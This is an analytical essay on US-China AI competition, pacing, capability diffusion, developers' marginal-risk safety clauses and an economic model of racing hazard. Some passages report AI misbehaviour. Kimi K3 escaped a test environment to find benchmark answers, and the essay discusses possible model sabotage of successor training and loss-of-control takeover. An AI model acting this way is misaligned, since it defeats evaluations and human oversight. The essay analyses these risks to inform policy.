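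With more chips, a company can run more experiments at once and more AI systems as researchers, but doubling its chips doesn't double the speed of its research. Parrack estimates that an advantage of 3.5 to 1 in chips makes research about 1.9 times as fast (close to the square root of 3.5) when both companies have equally capable models. An American company with that advantage could match its Chinese counterpart's speed with about 29% of its chips and use the rest for safety, security and customers. If it used twice as many chips for research as the Chinese company, the square-root rule would make its research about 1.4 times as fast, so its lead would grow.

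Parrack also thinks a steadier pace might not slow progress, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. For instance, a company that makes 0.9 units of progress a month without accidents makes 10.8 units in a year, while one that makes 1 unit a month but loses six weeks to accidents makes 10.5. Pacing would also give American companies time to improve their security, which matters because a lead is worth little if a foreign government can steal the model overnight or copy most of it through distillation.

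Computing power also determines how many copies of a model a country can run. If China put half its chips into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much computing power left to run models (8.5 units to China's 0.5). Parrack argues that this would allow several AI defenders for each Chinese attacker. That would help against cyberattacks and in a military contest. It would help much less if a system escaped its developer's control, because China could cause such a disaster with far fewer chips than the United States has.

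Parrack's argument and the AI Futures Project's reply are partly about different questions. Parrack shows that the United States might slow down a good deal without falling permanently behind. The AI Futures Project doubts that the time gained would be enough to make superintelligence safe. Both could be right, because a country may be able to sustain a moderate slowdown for years but not the near-halt that the safety problem requires.

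The compute argument depends on the present ratio lasting. Parrack considers what would happen if export controls failed, or if China pooled its chips while American companies could not. If three equal Chinese companies pooled their chips, an American company's advantage would fall from 3.5:1 to about 1.2:1, and its research would be only about 8% faster. It could then divert almost no chips from research if it wanted to keep up.

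### A lead of 12 to 24 months

In May, four months before Amodei called for pacing, his company, Anthropic, argued for a wider American lead. It wrote that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones and that "it may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead". If the plan worked, China would not match the models that American companies released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030.

The claim holds only if the government stops chip smuggling and tightens controls on chipmaking equipment. It would also have to deal with foreign data centres, because American export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. The *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models remotely in Southeast Asian data centres. Anthropic also wants Congress to make clear that distillation through false accounts is illegal. Tighter chip controls would help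 limit distillation too, because a developer needs enough computing power to make good use of what it copies.

Anthropic bases its confidence on chips. It cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and a study in which stricter controls leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. It expects the advantage to compound, because companies with more chips can run more experiments and find better methods, and their models increasingly help build the next ones.

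In the simple model, a faster leader is not enough to produce a lead that long. At a pace of v units a month, the gap settles at (v − 0.4)/0.1 units, and the follower is

10 − 4/v

months behind. Doubling the leader's pace from 1 to 2 widens the gap from 6 units to 16, but the lag grows only from 6 months to 8. However fast the leader goes, the lag stays below 10 months, because a wider gap gives the follower more to learn.

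Reducing what the follower learns from the leader works better. If controls halve this learning, to a twentieth of the gap each month, and the leader advances 1 unit a month, the lag eventually reaches 12 months. Starting from 6 months in May 2026, it would grow to only 9.8 months by January 2028. Cutting the learning by three quarters would bring the lag to 13.1 months by then, and stopping it completely would bring it to 18. To reach 24 months by then, controls would have to stop the learning completely and also cut the follower's own progress from 0.4 units a month to 0.1.

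These results depend on invented numbers, but they suggest that the two ends of Anthropic's range require very different policies. Epoch AI's index is consistent with this, since the largest gap it shows between American and Chinese models since 2023 is 14 months. A 12-month lead looks attainable with much stricter enforcement. A 24-month lead by 2028 would probably require almost complete control of chips and model access, as well as little progress by Chinese chipmakers.

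Stricter controls could also let the leader slow down without shrinking the gap. If they halve what the follower learns, the leader can slow from 1 unit a month to 0.7 and the gap still settles at 6, since (0.7 − 0.4)/0.05 = 6. On this view, Anthropic's wish in May for a wider lead is compatible with its wish in September for slower progress, as long as the lead comes from holding the follower back and the leader doesn't use it to go faster.

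Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes much of this in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Ding first objects to the deadline, since Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027 when he wrote in January 2025, but by May 2026 Anthropic's date was 2028. Ding also thinks the military and economic effects will take much longer than Anthropic expects, because armies took decades to make full use of electricity. If AI takes ten years or more to change the balance of power, a lead of a year or two matters less, and the drawbacks of export controls matter more, including the risk that China may build its own chip industry sooner.

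A commenter replied that Ding hardly considers the possibility of very rapid progress. METR's findings at Anthropic, published about five months later, strengthen that objection. They don't refute Ding's point about adoption, since an army or a hospital can be slow to use a model however quickly a company builds it. But a dangerous model can do harm before most organisations have adopted it. Anthropic sees little evidence that China's chipmakers will challenge American and allied ones.

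Anthropic also expects a neck-and-neck race to make companies in both countries less careful and governments reluctant to regulate. Ding doubts that a large American lead would be safer, and quotes Armstrong and colleagues' finding that adding teams to a race sometimes reduces the danger. That finding is about the number of teams, and it applies when each team knows only its own capability. When teams know each other's capabilities, the same model supports Anthropic's view. Better support for Ding's doubt comes from the later models in which a leader is more willing to slow down when a cooperative rival is close behind.

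The two sides also disagree about how a wider lead would affect talks with China. Anthropic expects China to be easier to engage on safety when the United States has a large advantage. Ding replies that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation, especially if an agreement relied on devices built into chips to verify what each side was doing. The international deal that the AI Futures Project wants would need verification, so controls that lengthen the American lead could make the longer slowdown harder to negotiate.

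## When catching up puts a capability in more hands

Besides making capabilities arrive earlier and encouraging racing, releases can spread a capability to more people and organisations. A gap-closing release can do this without raising the frontier or making any rival hurry. Spread matters most for misuse, because each new holder may want to do harm. Open weights spread a capability furthest, and their developer can't recall them.

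### Access and performance

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of training getting cheaper over time. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that each developer gets a better model for the same money.

Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every two years, and that better image-recognition algorithms halved the computation needed for a given accuracy about every nine months. If a general-purpose model followed both trends, the cost of training it to a fixed level would halve every six and a half months. A model that cost $100 million to train at first would cost $1 million to train to the same level after about three and a half years.

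The largest investors therefore tend to discover a dangerous capability first, and smaller developers reach it later, when the leaders already have something better.

Open weights remove most of the wait for a capability to become affordable. Someone who could never raise $1 million for training can download the model and pay only for the computers to run it. So the terms of a release can matter as much as how close the model is to the frontier, because an open-weight model some months behind can reach far more people than a restricted frontier model.

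### A strong model for a few people, a weaker one for everyone

Suppose a developer gives a very capable model to vetted organisations, where 10,000 people can use it. If one in a million such people would attempt a serious attack, the expected number of attackers is 0.01. If the model gives each attacker a 20% chance of success, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.002.

Another developer releases a weaker model with open weights, and 10 million people use it. If one in 100,000 of these unvetted users attempts an attack, there will be 100 attackers. If the model gives each of them a 1% chance of success, one attack will succeed on average. The weaker model therefore carries 500 times the misuse risk of the restricted model, even though each attacker is a twentieth as likely to succeed with it. Even if the restricted model guaranteed success, it would lead to an average of only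 0.01 successful attacks.

These numbers are invented, and the order can reverse when an attack requires a skill that the weaker model lacks completely, because even a hundred attackers using that model would all fail at the same step and do no damage. The restricted model then accounts for all the risk, including the risk that someone steals it.

Two government testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found both situations in one open-weight model, Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step attack to take over a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. At that rate, if attempts are independent, someone who can make 22 attempts has a 90% chance of at least one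 success.

In the other test, models had to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The best American models gained full control in 20 of 41 cases on average, and K3 in none. Repeated attempts help much less when the success rate is close to zero. They may also help less on a real network, because the simulation had no active defenders, was built with a way in, and didn't penalise actions that would set off alarms. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting either kind of attack.

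Vetting users does little to reduce the risk of loss of control, because the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that a capable model might carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe if people rely on it heavily and it has wide access to sensitive systems. Anthropic expects this danger to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could influence how they train and test its successors. A restricted frontier model is the most likely to have both the ability and the access needed for such sabotage.

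Weaker open-weight models also carry this risk. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. If a more capable open-weight model behaved like this, no single organisation could switch off every copy.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Restricted access gives defenders a head start, which ends when the capability spreads. Pilz and colleagues argue that the success of protective measures depends on how long it lasts.

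Anthropic gave defenders such a head start with Claude Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April, gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It warned that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", possibly to people who wouldn't use them safely.

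By the day of the announcement, the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the fault. The maintainers had already fixed both. LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public* reports that the model found 271 flaws in the Firefox browser.

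Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Suppose defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every three months. If attackers get a comparable model after seven months, 20% of the flaws are still open. If a gap-closing release gives it to them after four months, 40% are still open. Getting the model three months earlier doubles the number of flaws attackers can use, even though the frontier hasn't moved.

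Other models approached Mythos Preview within weeks:

| Model | Weeks after Mythos Preview | Who could use it | Hacking ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 | Anyone, through a service with safeguards | Same class as Mythos |
| GLM-5.2 | 10 | Anyone, with open weights | Similar at targeted bug-finding, weaker overall |
| Kimi K3 | 16 | Anyone, with open weights | Completed the simulated network attack in 1 of 10 attempts, against 6 of 10 for a later version of Mythos Preview |
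| GLM-5.3 | 18 | Selected security partners at first | 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, against 83.1% for Mythos Preview |
| GPT-6 Astra | 21 | Broad release through a service with safeguards | "Critical" by OpenAI's own rating |

The head start was shortest for finding flaws. Sivesind's *Alert* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, performed roughly as well as Mythos on targeted bug-finding. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's overall hacking ability on par with that of Claude Opus 4.6, a February release from Anthropic that Mythos Preview clearly surpassed. Two months later, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 narrowly beat Mythos Preview's CyberGym score, as listed in *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. GLM-5.3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at turning flaws into attacks, according to Axios' *A Chinese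 lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found a similar split. K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from failed approaches more reliably than GLM-5.2, but it didn't turn its research on new flaws into a confirmed effect on security. So defenders had about ten weeks before an open-weight model came close at finding flaws, and at least four months before one came close at exploiting the hardest ones. Epoch AI's broader estimate of a six- to seven-month lag in cybersecurity fits the longer figure.

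Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could bypass GLM-5.2's safeguards.

Some sceptics doubted that Mythos Preview was special enough to restrict, pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of hacking benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concluded that Mythos Preview was a real jump in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also called it a step up, mainly because of multi-step attacks. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a version tested in May beat GPT-5.5 and was the first model to complete both of the institute's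 simulated networks.

If that assessment is right, the restriction protected the public mainly against more capable exploitation, and much less against the discovery of new flaws. Its benefit is also hard to separate from that of the model itself. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April, defenders could still have used it, but attackers would have had access at the same time.

The approach works only if defenders can fix the weakness. Software makers can patch a flaw within weeks, but there is no comparable way to protect the human body from a new toxin. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for an agent designed with a weaker model. In such fields, a longer gap still delays the danger, but defenders may make little progress in that time.

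### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A follower can also try to spread its model's general abilities without the dangerous ones. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, introduced in October 2026. It removed hacking material from the training data and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general coding. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

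On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model solved 81.0% of tasks, and a similar version without the filtering solved 90.5%. The filtering doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. But K3 had solved 33.3% three months earlier, so the filtering reduced the improvement from 57.2 percentage points to 47.7, or by only about a sixth.

Most of the rest probably came from better general coding and reasoning, which hacking also requires. Moonshot could hardly remove those without ruining the product. A user may also recover part of what Moonshot took out by training the downloaded model on hacking material. The filtering therefore adds the expense of retraining, which could deter an amateur but probably not a government.

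The cuts did change how K3.1 Pro compared with its open-weight rivals. By Moonshot's count, the best of them, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, solved 85.7% of the same tasks. K3.1 Pro would have beaten that score by almost 5 points without the cuts, but instead fell nearly 5 points short of it.

Moonshot also argues that open weights help defenders, because more organisations can check their own software, including old systems that receive little attention. This is an advantage over Project Glasswing, which began with about 50 organisations. A leading developer is unlikely to choose a small hospital for early access. But the hospital may also lack the staff to run an open-weight model and repair the flaws it finds, while a criminal needs only one unrepaired flaw.

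### Rules that take other developers' models into account

Moonshot judged its release partly by what others had already achieved. Some developers' safety policies allow the same comparison. This comparison makes catching up look less serious than moving ahead.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the most explicit clause on rivals. OpenAI may lower its safeguards in a risk area only after it has rigorously confirmed that a rival has built or released a system with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

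Even without this clause, OpenAI's reviewers consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when they decide whether safeguards are sufficient. The text dates from April 2025, but OpenAI still used the framework to rate GPT-6 Astra in its *Safety overview* (2026). Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that the framework doesn't guarantee any particular precaution.

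Anthropic moved in the same direction when it dropped its safety pledge in February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it had pledged to "keep risks below acceptable levels", a standard that applied to the absolute risk of its own models, whatever other developers did. The new version of the policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also lets Anthropic justify going ahead partly by marginal risk, the risk its systems add to what other AI systems already pose.

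If Anthropic relies on that argument while the industry's absolute risk is high, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must both approve the risk report. GovAI notes that these reports cover overall as well as marginal risk, which lets Anthropic say publicly that the industry's total risk is unacceptable.

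An appendix makes one of Anthropic's strictest promises depend on the size of its lead. If the company has or will soon have a model that can largely automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A gap-closing release can therefore free the leader from its promise to wait, even if the follower's model adds no danger. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but it doesn't commit to that.

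Meta's 2025 framework reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario. Read literally, that wording excludes any model that only matches something people can already download, however dangerous the model is.

### The marginal-risk argument

The reasoning behind these rules has five steps:

1. A release should count as dangerous only to the extent that it increases total risk, since withholding a model that changes nothing makes nobody safer.
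2. Another model already has the same dangerous capability.
3. People who would misuse the new model can already get the other one, and its safeguards are no stronger.
4. The release won't make other developers hurry or take less care.
5. It therefore adds little risk, and even modest benefits can justify it.

Developers can easily misjudge how models' capabilities compare. A company that looked only at bug-finding in June could have concluded that GLM-5.2 had already given everyone Mythos's abilities. But GLM-5.2 fell short of Mythos on CAISI's broader tests, so releasing the weights of a model as strong as Mythos would have added a lot of risk.

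How people get access matters just as much. When GPT-6 Astra is available only through a service that monitors its users, releasing equally capable open weights would remove a barrier that still stops some attackers. The argument is much stronger when a company offers a model with safeguards after someone else has released equally capable open weights. Today the leaders mostly keep their weights closed and many followers publish theirs, so the argument is usually weaker for followers.

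Kimi K3.1 Pro is a more favourable case, because DeepSeek's open-weight model had already scored higher on the same test. But Kimi could still solve tasks that DeepSeek's model can't. If their failures were independent, the two models would between them solve 97% of the tasks, compared with 85.7% for DeepSeek's alone. The real figure is probably much lower, because models tend to fail on the same hard tasks, but Kimi's lower score doesn't prove that its marginal risk is zero.

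The claim that a release won't affect other developers is the weakest, because it assumes the release won't cause harm by intensifying the race. A follower's release may add almost nothing to what attackers can do and still lead the frontier developer to shorten its tests or drop a commitment that depended on having a lead. A calculation that covers only misuse would miss both effects.

### The ratchet

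According to the ratchet objection, each release in a series can add little risk beyond the one before while the total grows without limit. Suppose a rule allows any release that raises the existing risk by no more than 5%. At their 2026 pace, OpenAI and Anthropic together put out about 23 major releases a year. If each release used the full allowance, total risk would roughly triple in a year (1.05²³ ≈ 3.1) without any release breaking the rule.

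Defence can offset some of this. In the example, defenders would have to remove about 9% of the risk every month to keep the total risk constant. They may manage that for software flaws if enough people install patches, but it is harder to imagine for biological weapons.

A release that only matches existing models adds less than 5%, and perhaps nothing, but the level it may match keeps rising. Under Moonshot's stated aim, an open-weight model may go as far as the absolute frontier, which the closed leaders set. Each time a leader releases a better model, an open-weight developer can publish a more dangerous one and still truthfully say that it hasn't extended the frontier. Together, frontier-pushing and gap-closing releases can give everyone capabilities that no developer would have released to everyone in a single step.

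The same problem can affect safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's filters block 99% of harmful requests and a rival's comparable model blocks 50%. If OpenAI lowered its rate to 60%, its filters would still be more protective than the rival's, but they would let through 40 times as many harmful requests as before. OpenAI would also have to judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It might reach that judgment if attackers were already using the rival's model, because it would be measuring the increase from a level of risk that already includes that model.

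Developers that all follow OpenAI's clause can't keep weakening their safeguards in response to one another, since each must keep its safeguards stronger than those of the developer it points to. How low their safeguards can go depends on the developer that accepts no such rule.

A fixed baseline would limit how much risk could build up over successive releases. If the rule capped total risk at 50% above its level on a chosen date, the ninth release in the example would break it. Anthropic uses a similar baseline for one threshold, which is whether a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. It suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so later releases by rivals don't weaken the test. This makes growth in total risk easier to see, but the policy doesn't set a level at which that growth must end, or require Anthropic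 to stop alone if a model passes the threshold and others continue.

Anthropic replies, as it does when arguing against pausing alone, that the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic wrote in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. The reply is most convincing when a model with the capability can already be downloaded, because withholding another model then does little to hinder an attacker.

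The argument is least convincing when it comes from the first developer to offer a capability, which has no rival's model to point to. It also depends on the assumption that other developers' choices are fixed. In August, Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 on safety grounds and gave selected partners access first. Baptista and Chen note that its announcement echoed Anthropic's Project Glasswing, and quote Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly giving safety as a reason for such a delay. This one case doesn't show that Anthropic's example caused the decision, since Chinese officials and customers had their own reasons to worry about hacking.

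A delay can also be useful even if a rival soon makes it pointless to continue. If defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every three months, one extra month leaves attackers with about a fifth fewer. Withholding open weights gives defenders that month only if nobody else releases a comparable model in the meantime, so the benefit depends on how many other developers are close behind.

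## Putting both harms on one scale

People usually measure earlier-arrival harm in months and describe racing harm as a change in developers' behaviour, which makes the two hard to compare. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 paper by the economist Li Gan, measures the effects of both a month of delay and competitive pressure in a common unit, cumulative hazard. Its numbers come from an illustrative scenario and don't estimate the actual chance of catastrophe, but they show how the two harms relate.

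### What a month of delay is worth

The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Several equally capable labs each choose what share of their computing power to use for capability research. Each also uses 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs decide. A catastrophe means AI escaping human control, so the model leaves out misuse. Any lab's AI can cause a catastrophe, which destroys every lab's future profits.

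Delay gives safety researchers more time to learn but prolongs exposure to the systems already in use. In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts all later hazard by 64%. With three labs racing, one more month of delay removes about 0.11 from the cumulative hazard through extra knowledge and adds about 0.03 through longer exposure. The net reduction is 0.083, or 8.3% a month, which Gan calls the value of a month.

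Formally, if x is the share of computing power that goes to capability research, the value of a month is

V(x) = H′(x) / τ(x),

where H′(x) is the rate at which cumulative hazard rises with x, and τ(x) is the number of months saved per unit of x. Suppose all labs cut their research share from 50% to 25%. The takeoff period lengthens only from 18 months to 22.1, because halving the chips does not halve the speed of research and the slower labs have more chips later on. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 66%. In cumulative hazard that is a drop of 0.31 over 4.1 months, an average of 7.6% a month.

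### The pull of the prize

If the labs get through the takeoff period safely, each keeps a business worth some amount B. One of them also wins a prize, commercial leadership, worth three times as much. Lab n's chance of winning depends on its arrival date Tₙ:

pₙ = e^(−κTₙ) / (e^(−κT₁) + … + e^(−κT_N)).

Here N is the number of labs and κ measures how much it helps to arrive early. Gan sets κ at 0.075 a month, so a lab that arrives a year before a rival is 2.5 times as likely to win as that rival. If it has two rivals and both arrive a year later, its chance of winning is 55%, compared with a third if all three arrive together.

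Suppose one of N level labs speeds up enough to arrive a month sooner. It gains r, the monthly discount rate, because it gets its profits earlier. It also gains κ(N − 1)π/N from its better chance at the prize, where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The industry's cumulative hazard rises by only V/N, since the other labs have not sped up. The lab keeps speeding up until the hazard cancels the gains:

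V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N, or V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

If there are three labs, r is 0.25% a month and π is one half, the right-hand side is 8.3%. Of this, 0.25 percentage points come from ordinary discounting, 0.5 from each lab weighing only its own third of the hazard, and the remaining 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it would cut cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, no lab can gain on a rival, and the labs take all of the hazard into account. They then accept another month of delay if it would cut cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025, a threshold 33 times lower.

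| Case | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, no contest for a prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

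The 69-month figure may be unrealistic. Computing power would grow about 2,900-fold in that time, so by the end even 0.06% of it would exceed everything the labs had at the start. Investors are unlikely to keep paying for so many chips while capability research nearly stops. The rule that allows at most 12 months of delay is more realistic, but it lowers the risk by much less.

### How much the contest explains

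The main inputs come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. "For the sake of example", the group supposes three companies, an 18-month takeoff and a chance of irreversible AI takeover that is 75% at full speed and around 40% if the government caps each company's risk. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, and chooses the value of κ that makes them do so.

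The contest's 7.5 points are therefore what is left after subtracting the other factors. At a research share of 50%, another month of delay would remove 8.3% of hazard. Discounting and shared hazard explain why a lab would give up the first 0.75 points of that reduction. The contest must explain the rest, because otherwise the labs in the model would slow down.

Real developers might instead race because they think the danger is smaller. Gan finds that discounting and shared hazard alone push labs past a research share of 50% if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%. A company whose leaders believed those figures would hurry even if it gained nothing by being first. In that case, a follower that catches up would add little pressure, and evidence of danger might slow the leader more than a longer lead would.

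The contest's share of the added risk also depends on which cause is removed first. With three labs, racing carries 69 percentage points more risk than the common rule. Ending the contest first removes 63 of those points, or 91%. If the labs first start to count all the hazard their own research adds, research falls to 3.1% and the risk to 33%, and ending the contest then closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the effects of the contest and the undercounting multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard it adds will accept three times as much hazard for the same prize.

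| Share of the gap that the contest explains | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

At the lower risk level, a month of delay is worth only 1.7%, and the total gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 points to 21. On average, shared hazard then explains more of that gap than the contest does. Some other inputs make the calibration impossible. For example, if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes three labs settle at a research share of 50%.

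### When a third lab joins two

A gap-closing release that turns an outsider into a serious contender resembles the step from two labs to three. In the model, this step shortens the takeoff period by 9.7 months, from 27.7 to 18. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75%, so cumulative hazard rises from about 0.76 to 1.39. Dividing that increase of 0.63 by 9.7 months gives 6.5% a month, which is between the hurdles for two labs (5%) and three (8.3%), as expected if lost time causes all the damage.

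Racing adds risk here only by making dangerous capabilities arrive sooner, because every lab spends 5% on safety however close its rivals are. Estimating the harm from racing at 0.63 and then adding 6.5% for each of the 9.7 lost months would therefore count the same harm twice. That would give a cumulative hazard of 2.02 and a probability of 87% instead of 75%.

Racing does separate harm when it makes developers less careful without changing when capabilities arrive. The companion paper by Gan suggests how large this harm could be. In it, a lab diverts computing power from its customers to safety research, mostly early in the takeoff. Capabilities arrive on the same dates, but the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, a reduction of 0.67 in cumulative hazard. If a closer rival led labs to abandon such a programme, the harm would be about as large as that from the third lab, and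 it would add to any harm from earlier arrival.

A single sum can therefore hold both harms:

ΔH ≈ mV + A.

Here m is the number of months by which dangerous capabilities arrive sooner, whether the release speeds up research directly or prompts a rival to hurry. The quantity A is the hazard added even if arrival dates don't change, for example because a developer cuts its safety work. A frontier-pushing release raises m directly, while a gap-closing release raises it only through other developers' reactions but may also raise A.

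On this scale, a new contender adds more risk than most frontier-pushing releases. Starting from two labs, a release that brings arrival forward by one month adds about 0.05 to cumulative hazard and raises the probability of catastrophe from 53% to roughly 55%. Direct acceleration would have to total 9.7 months to add as much hazard as a third lab, and the ChatGPT estimates suggest that a single release may bring later models forward by only a few weeks.

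Most gap-closing releases, though, bring an existing competitor somewhat nearer to the leader rather than creating a new contender, and the model's formulas imply that this changes little. If the leader expects to arrive a year before two level rivals, its hurdle is about 7.0%. With a three-month lead the hurdle is 8.2%, close to the 8.3% when all three are level. A follower that closes a three-month gap therefore gives the leader almost no new reason to hurry. This result depends on the fitted κ, which makes a lead of a few months worth rather little. Closing the gap would matter far more in a market where three months decided the outcome.

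The third lab's effect also depends on how hazard is divided among the labs. In the main version, a third lab adds no hazard at a given pace, because the same total is split among three labs instead of two. Gan also tries a version in which each lab carries a fixed amount. In that version, two labs race almost as hard as three, with a hurdle of 7.5%. Interpolating between the published cases gives them a takeoff of about 20 months and a 56% chance of catastrophe. Adding the third lab still raises the risk to 75%, but only about a fifth of the added hazard comes from the other two speeding up. The rest comes from the third lab's own AI. That part is closer to the harm from spread than to the harm from racing, and a longer lead for the first two labs would not reduce it.

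### If the labs shared everything

The model's most surprising result is that labs slow to the same pace as under the common rule, without anyone forcing them to, if they all immediately publish everything they learn about making AI more capable. They then work from one frontier and arrive on the same day, so extra research can't improve any lab's chance at the prize. A lab that speeds up also speeds up all the others, so it faces the full increase in hazard for each month it gains, and its hurdle drops to 0.25% a month.

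A follower who publishes open weights may not make the race safer, because real releases fall short of the ideal. Gan lists three reasons: they come late, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what domestic labs publish. A lab that publishes after three months can stay three months ahead, which makes its chance of winning 1.25 times each rival's. Open weights also reveal less than a full account of how a developer trained a model, and they give the model to people who may misuse it. Most importantly, the leaders would have to publish too, because a follower that gives away a model three months behind the frontier doesn't stop the leader from pulling ahead in private.

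The AI Futures Project proposes a narrower use of the same incentive. It would require companies to devote perhaps 25% of their computing power to safety research and publish nearly all the code and results. A company that used this computing power for capability research would pay for the research alone but share the benefit with its competitors, so auditors wouldn't need to judge which experiments really concern safety. But the group hesitates to recommend that American companies publish all their research without an international deal, because Chinese companies would benefit.

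### One lab's restraint and the White House accord

In the model, a leader that slows down alone reduces the probability of catastrophe, but much less than a common rule would. If one of three labs cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two lower theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability falls from 75% to 57%. The common rule would lower it to 6%, so one lab acting alone achieves 27% of the possible reduction. About 14 of the 18 percentage points come from the hazard that lab no longer creates, and the other 4 come from its rivals slowing down.

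Rivals don't always slow down when one lab holds back. If N labs are close to level, a little restraint by one makes the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times B, the amount each lab keeps anyway. For three labs the threshold is 3, and the baseline prize is worth exactly three times B, so the others barely respond to a small change. For four labs the threshold is 8, so the others would speed up if the prize were still worth three times B.

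The most recent attempt at joint restraint in the United States, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, does not cover speed. The chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83*.) Each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that they work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord mentions possible future laws but sets no penalties. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies can define the scope of their own oversight. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start".

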